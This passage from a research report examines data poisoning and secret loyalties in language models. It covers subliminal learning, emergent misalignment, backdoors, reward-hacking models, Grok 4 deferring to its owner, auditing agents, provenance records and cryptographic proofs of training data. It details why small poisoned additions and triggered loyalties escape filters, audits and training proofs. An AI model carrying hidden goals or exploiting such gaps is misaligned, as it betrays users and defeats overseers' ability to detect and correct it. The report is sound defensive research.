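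The lowest share of poison in this test, 3.125%, is almost 20,000 times the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' largest run. At 0.00016%, a random sample of 100 documents would have about one chance in 6,000 of containing any poison. If the reviewer caught every poisoned document but also wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, about one in 12,500 flagged documents would be poisoned. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can recognise some blatantly poisoned conversations, but it does not show that anyone could find a few hundred of them in a pretraining corpus.

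The filters that developers already run on web text are no substitute, as they mostly select for quality. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a test on text from Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. One widely used quality filter passed 42.6% of this text, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The study also ran three published sets of poisoned examples through standard filters, alongside clean versions of the same data. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poisoned version survived.

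### Using the data to question the model

Auditors can also examine the trained model, and this is where the training data may help them most. In a January 2026 note that it described as rough, Forethought suggested that auditors would probably catch a secret loyalty in one of today's models even if they could only question it. The tests by Lamerton and Roger suggest otherwise, at least for a narrow loyalty. They questioned their models in five ways, including asking directly and giving them the start of a confession to complete.

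None of the five methods worked when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or even when the auditor knew the circumstances in which the loyalty operated. When the auditor knew the principal, success rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the method. For the three models trained on diluted poison, the rates never exceeded 3.3%. An automated auditing agent did no better without full information.

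The dataset review had found poisoned conversations without any information about the principal or even the kind of problem to look for. But these models were unusually narrow, and the loyalty often failed to appear in unfamiliar conversations. The researchers also did not examine the models' internal workings, which might have revealed more.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) compared auditors with different levels of access. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not discover it.

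This suggests that fuller access makes a large difference, but only one team lacked it, so we can't tell how large. We also can't separate the effect of the data from that of the weights, because the three successful teams had both. All four teams investigated a model that had a hidden objective, so the game did not measure false alarms.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built on that game and tested each kind of access separately. Their auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. It examined eight models fine-tuned to misbehave and five with harmless fine-tuning, 20 times each, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. No single example in the harmful datasets was bad enough for ordinary content moderation to catch. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of audits of the harmless models would exceed it.

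| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| The data and questions to the model | 20.3% |
| The data, questions and a safety test adapted to what the auditor had found | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

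Seeing the training data helped the auditor much more than only questioning the model, and it helped most when the auditor could act on what it had read. In one case, the auditor saw from a few training examples that the model had learned to write in a code. The auditor then asked a dangerous question in that code, and the fine-tuned model answered, while the original model couldn't decode it. A standard safety test would have used plain English and missed the problem.

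The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When no false alarms were allowed, the detection rate with all the tools fell to 6.2%, while the rate for the combination in the fifth row was still 45.3%. Newer models might also do better than Sonnet 4.

These auditors judged a whole dataset and model together, which reduces the problem of false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a developer with 500 fine-tuning datasets would get about five false alarms and could investigate each one thoroughly. The auditors also knew which model to treat as the harmless original, but nobody has an equivalent for a model's first pretraining run.

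Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything a model trains on. Companies could use the record to remove poison before training and to guide audits afterwards. Forethought expects that without this record, audits of the model will eventually stop being enough, because more capable models will be better at keeping secrets.

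### Why post-training data is easier to audit

OLMo 2's pretraining data has about 1,800 times as many documents as its post-training data. The table shows what a search for 250 poisoned items would involve at each stage, assuming a reviewer that catches all of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other items.

| | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 3,081 million | 1.7 million |
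| Cost of a full reading at $1 per million tokens | $4.6 million | $1,600 |
| Random sample for a 95% chance of including poison | 37 million | 20,000 |
| False alarms | 3.1 million | 1,700 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 8 |

At a minute each, one person could sort the post-training alarms in about a week. Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 conversations would be even easier to come across. They would make up 3.5% of a collection this size, so a random sample of 85 items would have a 95% chance of including at least one, although it might not look suspicious.

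Post-training data is also easier to judge. A web page can be biased or violent for many innocent reasons, and developers train on many such pages. A fine-tuning example demonstrates how the assistant should behave, so a reviewer can ask whether the developer would want the model to answer that way. Because developers commission or generate much of this data, they should also be able to find out who wrote a suspicious example.

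That is encouraging for detecting secret loyalties, because an insider would probably use post-training data to plant one. But most of this data isn't available to the public the way LAION-5B was, so outside auditors would depend on the developer for access, and an insider might have altered the records.

Some developers' post-training data is also much larger. K2-Horizon used 330 billion tokens for fine-tuning, which would cost $330,000 to read at $1 per million tokens. If each item were 1,000 tokens long, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 330,000 harmless items flagged. For reinforcement learning, auditors would also have to check the scoring rules, since a faulty rule can reward bad behaviour even if every task is harmless.

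Auditors can check every example in a small dataset and still miss the poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, few enough for one person to read in a couple of weeks. The researchers tried several filters that look for unusual examples, and a language model that judged each example's quality and safety. Most of these checks found none of the poison, and the best one missed more than half.

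## What if no document looks suspicious?

Auditors could read every document and still miss some hidden behaviours, because a model can pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. For such data, the most useful disclosure is which model wrote it, under what instructions and for whom. A loyalty could also arise without any poisoned document, in which case even a perfect record of the data would leave out the cause.

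### Subliminal learning

Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, which they call distillation. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that the student can take on traits that have nothing to do with that output. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. This teacher continues sequences of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else.
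3. The researchers fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers alone.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student becomes much more likely to name the owl. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes a more worrying version, in which the teacher model gave malicious answers. Students trained on its numbers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying the trait behind them.

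The effect is real but unreliable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 number sequences. When the teacher model preferred wolves, the share of the student's answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. But when they tested the same student without the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in its training, the share was 12.9%. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect also did not appear when they updated all the model's weights instead of training a small adapter. They concluded that subliminal learning was an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

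### Does the student need the same starting model?

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student were very similar, such as two fine-tuned versions of one base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested what the two have to share. They paired small models that differed in initial random weights, the order of pretraining data, or both. For each kind of pair, they counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student.

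| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point therefore matters a great deal but isn't necessary. The largest gain in the bottom row was 61.1 points. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they updated all of a model's weights, so it doesn't depend on adapters. Most of their models had 160 million parameters, and none was close to the size of a commercial model.

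These results make a developer's account of a model's ancestry more useful. If GPT-6 Astra started from fresh weights, as OpenAI's summary suggests, it should be less likely to pick up traits from the GPT-5 models that wrote some of its training data, though it still could.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues explain the role of the starting point with a mathematical argument, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount δ. On any prompt, its output differs from the starting model's by about Jδ, where J gives the effect of each weight on the output. A student that takes one small step towards the teacher's output, to reduce the squared error, changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

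δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student can't move away from the teacher, and it usually moves closer, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only a single small step, and real training takes thousands.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a closely matching shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the trait barely transferred. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

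It is less clear which part of the data carries the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In one family of models, this scrambled data still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, but in another it passed on only 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect.

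To the extent that frequencies across the dataset carry the trait, no single document contains it, so even a good reviewer who scores documents one at a time will not find it. A method that analyses the dataset as a whole may do better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites one that recovered a teacher's trait from the teacher's output by automatically optimising a prompt.

Number sequences are an artificial case, but Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that, in several model families, a favourable attitude to a chosen target survived every data-level defence they tried.

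### Narrow data, broad changes

Training data with an obvious subject can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

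In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues obtained the same result at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. In a later replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), between 16.67% and 35.00% of answers were misaligned across four models and three datasets.

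Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reviewers would need to know about cars to spot the subtle errors, and would probably put them down to poor quality. Mixing in correct examples reduced the effect, depending on the proportions. Advice and text written by real people, rather than generated for the purpose, had a weaker effect. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from such data only if the original model was slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

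How far a behaviour spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and tested them on others. The results roughly fitted

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and p_out is the rate on another subject. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. The constants α and β depend on the two subjects but were similar across models. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. Predictions for a model that the researchers had left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice.

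An auditor with the fine-tuning data could therefore test the model on the subject of that data, where bad behaviour should be most common, and use the result to estimate the rate on other subjects. But the auditor would need to know what behaviour to measure, which is difficult when a loyalty is secret.

Auditors also can't treat every change for the worse as a sign of poisoning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Dolly, an ordinary public dataset of instructions and answers, made three models substantially more likely to answer harmful requests.

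### Harmless facts that add up

Insecure code and bad advice are faulty, but accurate data can also change a model's persona. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on biographical facts about Hitler, and it took on a Hitler persona. Similarly, in experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a model trained on outdated bird names took on a nineteenth-century persona.

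In a related test, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*) put 90 to 102 facts about a historical figure in a model's prompt, as questions and answers, without training the model on them. Each fact was generic, such as the name of a dog. When a 32-billion-parameter model was given the facts about Hitler and asked its own name, it answered with his about 90% of the time. A reviewer who saw only one of these facts would have no reason to flag it.

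Banerjee and Aarne point out that, in Betley and colleagues' experiments, a model could acquire a backdoor even though neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data. Searching for repeated pairings of the two can expose a simple backdoor, but would find nothing here. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that an attack split between pretraining and post-training may look innocent at each stage, so reviewing the two datasets separately could miss it.

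The same data can also have different effects on different versions of a model. Wen and colleagues took a series of checkpoints from one pretraining run and fine-tuned each on the insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Auditors would need both the dataset and the checkpoint trained on it to know what the data did.

The experiments transferred preferences for particular animals, general malice, personas and favourable attitudes, all of which fall short of a secret loyalty. None produced a model that plans on behalf of a living principal, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists whether these mechanisms could do so as an open question. The experiments do show that finding nothing suspicious in the documents is weak evidence that the data is safe.

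### What a record of origin should contain

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record which model generated each synthetic sample, and take particular care with text from the model in training. But the model's name is not enough. In the owl experiment, the ordinary model and the owl-loving teacher have identical weights and differ only in an instruction. That instruction plainly states the trait, and it would appear in the generation log but not in the dataset, which contains only numbers.

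A useful provenance record for synthetic data would include:

- the exact version of the generating model, and the models and data that it was itself built from;
- the full instructions, including any system prompt;
- every model that filtered, selected or rewrote the text;
- the person or team who ordered the data, and their stated purpose.

A biased model can influence a dataset without writing any of it, so selection belongs on the list. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a model with a given trait scored existing examples and the researchers trained on those it favoured. A developer who did this could truthfully trace each selected example to an innocent source.

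In some forms of distillation, the teacher writes none of the text used to train the student. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write continuations of ordinary documents, while the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The preference still transferred, even though the researchers screened the text for the animal and related words. A complete archive of the text would contain nothing the teacher wrote, so only a record of the training method would reveal that a teacher was involved. Tang and colleagues also found that two teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their own training documents expressed the preference. An auditor would therefore want the teacher's training data too.

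The EU's public summary provides only part of such a record. Where a developer has to name a generating model, the European Commission's template also calls for a link to that model's own summary, if there is one, so a reader can sometimes look up how that model's training data was described. The template does not require developers to disclose the instructions given to the generating model, and it does not cover models used only to "clean or enrich" data.

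### What if the record is false?

Provenance records may be unreliable too, because whoever plants the data may also control the record. How serious this problem is depends on who the attacker is.

For text from the web, a developer can record the address and the date of collection, but usually can't tell which model wrote a page, if any did. Suppliers of private data could give a false account of how they made it. Banerjee and Aarne say more research is needed on how suppliers could prove where their data came from. An honest developer can keep a much more reliable record of data it generates itself, because its own software can log the model and instructions used.

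Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset, and a log of every change. An insider would have to defeat these controls and could no longer simply add a file and type in a false source. Company leaders could order staff to switch the controls off, but those staff would know, unless AI systems had replaced them.

An accurate record can also mislead. If the teacher model already has a hidden loyalty in its weights, its instructions may be ordinary. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty to its successors this way. Auditors would have to trace the chain of models back to one they had other reasons to trust. That chain may be long, because developers now generate trillions of tokens with models that were themselves trained on synthetic text.

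Auditors with access to the generating model could test part of the record by rerunning a sample of the logged instructions and comparing the results with the dataset. Blank and colleagues found that shifting a model's internal activity towards a trait made it better at predicting text it had written under the influence of that trait. Auditors might use this as a more sensitive check of whether a dataset fits the declared instructions better than instructions to favour one of the likely principals. However, Blank and colleagues tested only animals and emotions, and the method worked reliably only on a model's own text.

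No such test could check what the record says about the data's purpose or who it was for. That entry would still give investigators someone to question, and a false entry in a signed record would be evidence of intent, which the training documents themselves almost never provide.

### Grok 4 and loyalties that nobody planted

Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views became public within days of its release (The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, 2025). The system prompt contained no instruction to run these searches, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison, who documented the searches, thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended" (Willison, 2025).

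On 15 July xAI explained that the model's knowledge of its maker had led to the searches. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI responded by changing the system prompt. In an earlier revision of the prompt, xAI had said that a fix to the underlying model was coming.

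If xAI is right, a list of the training data would show nothing unusual. It would contain true and widely published facts, such as who owns xAI, and probably some examples that teach the model its name. The opinions that shaped the answers came from live searches, which the EU summary leaves out. Outsiders learned more from the visible searches and the system prompt than they would have from any summary of the data.

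Full access to the data would still help auditors test xAI's account. If they found post-training examples in which the assistant deferred to Musk, they would have good reason to doubt that account. Finding none would make it more plausible, but they would still have to rule out the other ways of shaping a model.

### Rewards and altered weights

Reinforcement learning can change a model's character without showing it any bad examples. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini ordinary questions and scored its answers with a second model that was instructed to reward inaccurate answers. o3-mini became broadly misaligned, though the only signal it received was the score.

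Rewarding a model for answers that suit a particular principal might produce a loyalty in the same way, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. The EU template does not require developers to disclose how they scored the answers, but a complete training transcript would include the scoring rule. If the grader was a model, auditors would need to examine that model too.

Someone with access to the weights may not need training data. Blank and colleagues gave a model a preference for particular animals by adjusting its internal activity as it ran, without fine-tuning. Banerjee and Aarne think that crude tampering with weights, such as setting many of them to zero, is fairly easy to detect because the model's performance drops below that of its saved checkpoints. Replacing the whole model with a compromised one that performs equally well would not cause this drop.

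The table sets out how much of each route a full release of the training documents would cover.

| Source of the behaviour | What the documents would show | What else auditors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by a biased model | The text, but probably not the bias | The generating model, its instructions and its ancestry |
| A teacher's probabilities | Only the student's own text | The teacher and the training method |
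| Harmless facts that add up | The facts, but not their combined effect | The checkpoint that trained on them |
| Rewards | The tasks, and the answers if the developer kept them | The scoring rule and any grader model |
| Edited or replaced weights | Nothing | Signed checkpoints and a check of the model in use |
| The model's own inference, as xAI describes | Ordinary facts | The system prompt and tests of the model in use |

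### What examining the model adds

A model audit can in principle detect a behaviour from any of these sources, because the auditor doesn't need to know how the behaviour got there. In Lamerton and Roger's tests of narrow loyalties, questioning alone caught little, so the case for audits depends mainly on examining a model's internals.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks the activity down into about 2.1 million features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. In some cases it was active before ordinary testing showed any misalignment. They also used about 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, without needing to find the data responsible. That may not work for a behaviour that appears only in response to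 a trigger, because clean post-training did little to remove the backdoors that Hu and colleagues implanted.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that fits this problem more closely. It uses the changes to a student model's weights, without the training data, to identify a trait the student picked up subliminally. Like the comparison of features, it requires the model as it was before fine-tuning.

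A loyalty may be harder to recognise than general malice. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests checking whether a model gives one person or organisation a special role in its decisions, compared with similar people or organisations. But any capable model knows a great deal about a head of government, and that knowledge may be difficult to tell apart from loyalty. A narrow loyalty tied to a trigger may also leave fewer traces. Auditors might find a slightly different trait from the one the teacher model had, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often pick up related traits.

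Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the trained model sometimes revealed an attack that had passed every check on the data, but did worse when the behaviour had a trigger. They recommend combining provenance records, checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model.

Results from Nief and colleagues show one way records and audits could help each other. Their student model named wolves in half its answers when given the system prompt used in its training, and in about one in eight without it. An auditor who didn't know that prompt could easily have concluded that the model was normal, but a record of the fine-tuning data would have included the prompt.

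An audit also applies only to the weights the auditors examined. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend regularly comparing a hash of the deployed model with the hash of the approved version, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. This is much harder during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to check against.

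## Can cryptography show that the declared data is what the model was trained on?

With little computation, cryptography can make any later change to a dataset detectable. It can also show that a particular document belongs to the dataset. Showing that a developer trained a model on that dataset and nothing else is much harder. By late 2026, researchers had carried out pretraining runs that outsiders can check step by step, but only for models of up to about two billion parameters. None of these methods can show whether the data is poisoned.

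### Hashes and Merkle trees

The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but any change to the file gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

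A developer can therefore commit to a dataset by publishing

C = H(dataset ‖ r),

where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret for the time being. If the developer later hands over the dataset and r, anyone can recompute C. The developer can't find a different dataset that gives the same C, and outsiders learn nothing about the data from C alone. Without r, an outsider who guessed the contents could hash the guess and see whether it was right.

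With this simple commitment, checking one document takes the whole dataset. A Merkle tree, also called a hash tree, avoids that. For a dataset of four documents, d₁ to d₄, the developer builds it in three steps:

1. Hash each document: h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄).
2. Hash the results in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄).
3. Hash those two together: root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

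The developer publishes only the root, which serves as the commitment. To prove that d₃ belongs to the dataset, the developer gives the verifier d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes d₃ to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the published root. This inclusion proof contains two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂, and the verifier sees none of the other documents. If the developer had changed d₃ after publishing the root, the result would not match.

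Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. With ten billion documents, a proof needs 34 hashes, since log₂(10,000,000,000) is about 33.2. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 1,088 bytes, while a list of every document's hash would take 320 gigabytes.

### Proving that an item is absent

A developer can also prove that a document is not in the dataset, if it sorts the hashes before building the tree. Suppose the four hashes, in order, begin with 1f, 4a, 93 and d0, and an investigator asks about a document whose hash begins with 6c. That hash would have to lie between 4a and 93. The developer gives inclusion proofs for those two, which also show that they are second and third in the tree, so nothing lies between them. For ten billion documents, the two proofs together would take about two kilobytes.

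The verifier has to know that the whole list is sorted, because otherwise the document could be somewhere else in it. An auditor can check the order from the hashes without seeing any documents. But the investigator must be able to compute the hash of the document in question, so the developer can't mix a secret random number into each hash. Without those random numbers, anyone who obtained the list could test guesses about what the dataset contains.

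The larger weakness is that hashes match only exact copies. If someone adds a space to a poisoned document, its hash changes completely, and the developer could truthfully prove that the original version is absent. This can easily happen by accident, because developers strip menus and formatting from web pages before training. An investigator who saved a page from the website would probably get a different hash from the developer's.

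*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for checking both the presence and the absence of data in training. It records a second kind of hash that lets a verifier search for fragments of text as well as whole batches of training data. Changing a character would then prevent a match only in the fragments that contain it. This helps the verifier find text with small edits, but not a document that someone has completely reworded. Absence proofs are therefore most useful for fixed files, such as the questions in a published test, and least useful against an attacker who can vary the text.

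### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A developer might use a commitment to support any of three claims:

- Membership: this document is in the committed set.
- Completeness: the committed set contains everything the developer used, at every stage of training.
- Derivation: these weights came from training on this set and nothing else.

An inclusion proof shows only that a document is in the committed dataset. Suppose a developer commits to ten billion clean documents but trains on those and another 250 that are poisoned. It can give a valid inclusion proof for every document it declared and a valid absence proof for each of the 250. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes and Merkle trees to keep records of data and training, and says that this layer protects the records but does not prove that the training was done correctly.

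A Merkle tree doesn't show what the developer left out of it. To test completeness, auditors could compare the committed set with outside records, such as suppliers' invoices, but these would rarely account for every file. A proof of derivation would be stronger evidence of completeness, provided that it covered training from the first random weights onwards. If it started from an existing model, it would cover only the data added since, and auditors would need another proof for the data behind that model, which could already have instilled a loyalty.

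Even a perfect proof that a model was trained on the declared data does not check what that data contains. Berghoff (2020) makes this point repeatedly in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a proposal from Germany's federal office for information security. The proposal guarantees that the developer used the data it provided, but someone must still check that data for manipulation. If a company's leaders put 60,000 loyalty-inducing conversations in the committed set, every proof will still be valid.

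### Proof-of-Training-Data

Most later work on derivation builds on two proposals. In Proof-of-Learning, published in 2021, a developer shows that it owns a model by presenting a record of the training, and a verifier reruns parts of it. The method aimed to stop cheats who wanted to use less computing power than the original training had, and other researchers soon found weaknesses in it. In 2023 Choi and colleagues took on the harder problem of Proof-of-Training-Data. Their adversary is the developer itself, which has plenty of computing power and wants to hide what it trained on.

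The developer gives the verifier its training transcript. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, and the verifier could not expect a matching result unless the starting point was fixed. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs from different random weights produce different but equally valid models, while a few steps from a committed starting state can be reproduced, apart from small rounding differences. Choi and colleagues therefore run tests that need little compute on every part of the transcript and retrain only selected segments.

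Their scheme begins before training, by taking away the developer's freedom to choose the initial weights and the order of the data. With that freedom, a developer might be able to construct a false history that ended in the right model. Instead, both must come from a random seed computed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r).

Here d₁ to dₐ are all the documents, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks to run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators turn s into the initial weights and the order of the documents. Changing one bit of one document gives a completely different order. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the developer can hardly have swapped in another dataset afterwards.

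To test that fit, the verifier relies on the tendency of a model to be unusually good, for a while, at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out documents) − (loss on d),

where W is a checkpoint, loss is the model's prediction error, and held-out documents are ones that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the average loss on held-out documents is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0. Then M is 0.2, which suggests that the model remembers something of d. In an honest run, the average M for a segment of data peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then fades. Invented checkpoints lack this peak. If a developer joined the start of one run to the end of another, the model's memory of the earlier segments would break off at the join.

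A related test catches developers who claim to have used data that they skipped. The verifier looks at how much M rose for each document during the segment, and sets a threshold that, say, 10% of the held-out documents fall below. It then computes

λ = (share of claimed documents below the threshold) ÷ (share of held-out documents below it).

Skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so λ is an upper limit on the share that the developer skipped. If only 2% of the claimed documents fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about 20% of all the claimed documents. A high λ doesn't prove cheating, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to retrain.

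Retraining is the most direct test. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, W₀, trains on the declared data, and compares its own result, Ŵ, with the developer's next checkpoint, W₁:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖).

The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. Dividing by the average distance travelled makes long and short segments comparable. Because different hardware rounds differently, even honestly reported segments have some error, and the verifier has to allow for it.

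Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also checked the memorisation effect on published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and found it was clearer in larger models. When the verifier sampled 1% of the documents, the new tests took 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

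### Why a small backdoor gets through

Choi and colleagues say that their method does not deal with small additions of data, and so can't detect inserted backdoors. The verifier can't test whether a model remembers a document that the verifier doesn't know about. In their experiments, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual when they added undeclared data to one segment, but the weights moved noticeably further than usual in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the discrepancy. The smallest addition they report, though, was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that implanted a gibberish backdoor came to 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer.

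The method also misses small direct changes to the weights, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't compute the seed from text the model hasn't generated yet. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods against an adversary who knew the rules of the check. Both Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data accepted manipulated training in at least one setting.

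An auditor who wants to catch a small addition by retraining has to pick a stretch that contains it. Berghoff gives the approximate chance that a falsified record goes unnoticed as

p ≈ exp(−a × v ÷ m),

where m is the number of stretches in the run, a is the number that the developer falsified, and v is the number that the auditor reruns at random. With 2,500 stretches, 5 of them false and 50 checked, the chance of missing all five is about 90%. The table turns the question round, using the slightly more exact formula (1 − v/m)^a.

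| Training steps with undeclared data | Share of steps to rerun for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 1 | 95% |

Random checks therefore take less work when the poison is spread over many updates than when it is concentrated in a few. If Souly and colleagues are right that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate poisoned updates, the auditor's job is easier, but their work did not establish how many are needed.

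A verifier who checks the right training step can still miss a poisoned document if its effect is too small to detect. A 1,680-token document would make up about 0.04% of a 4.7-million-token step. Its effect on the weights could easily be smaller than the error the verifier has to allow for when hardware differs. Much of the research since 2023 has been on reducing or eliminating that allowance.

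### Replaying training exactly

The tolerance is necessary because computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result, 100.4, rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds their sum to 100, the result, 100.8, rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, split long sums into thousands of parts, and different types of GPU split them differently.

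In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for an entire pretraining run. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that does every sum in a fixed order and gives bit-for-bit identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. The order of the documents depends only on a published random seed, not on how many machines take part. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens from a mix of 332 million documents, and released the data, the code, a hash for each step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

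An auditor can replay a training step and compare hashes, which must match exactly. A single undeclared document would almost certainly alter at least one bit, so it should produce a different hash. Donaghy and colleagues present this sensitivity as the main advance over earlier methods, which could miss a backdoor planted with a few data points. They add that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but it does let people know which data those biases could have come from.

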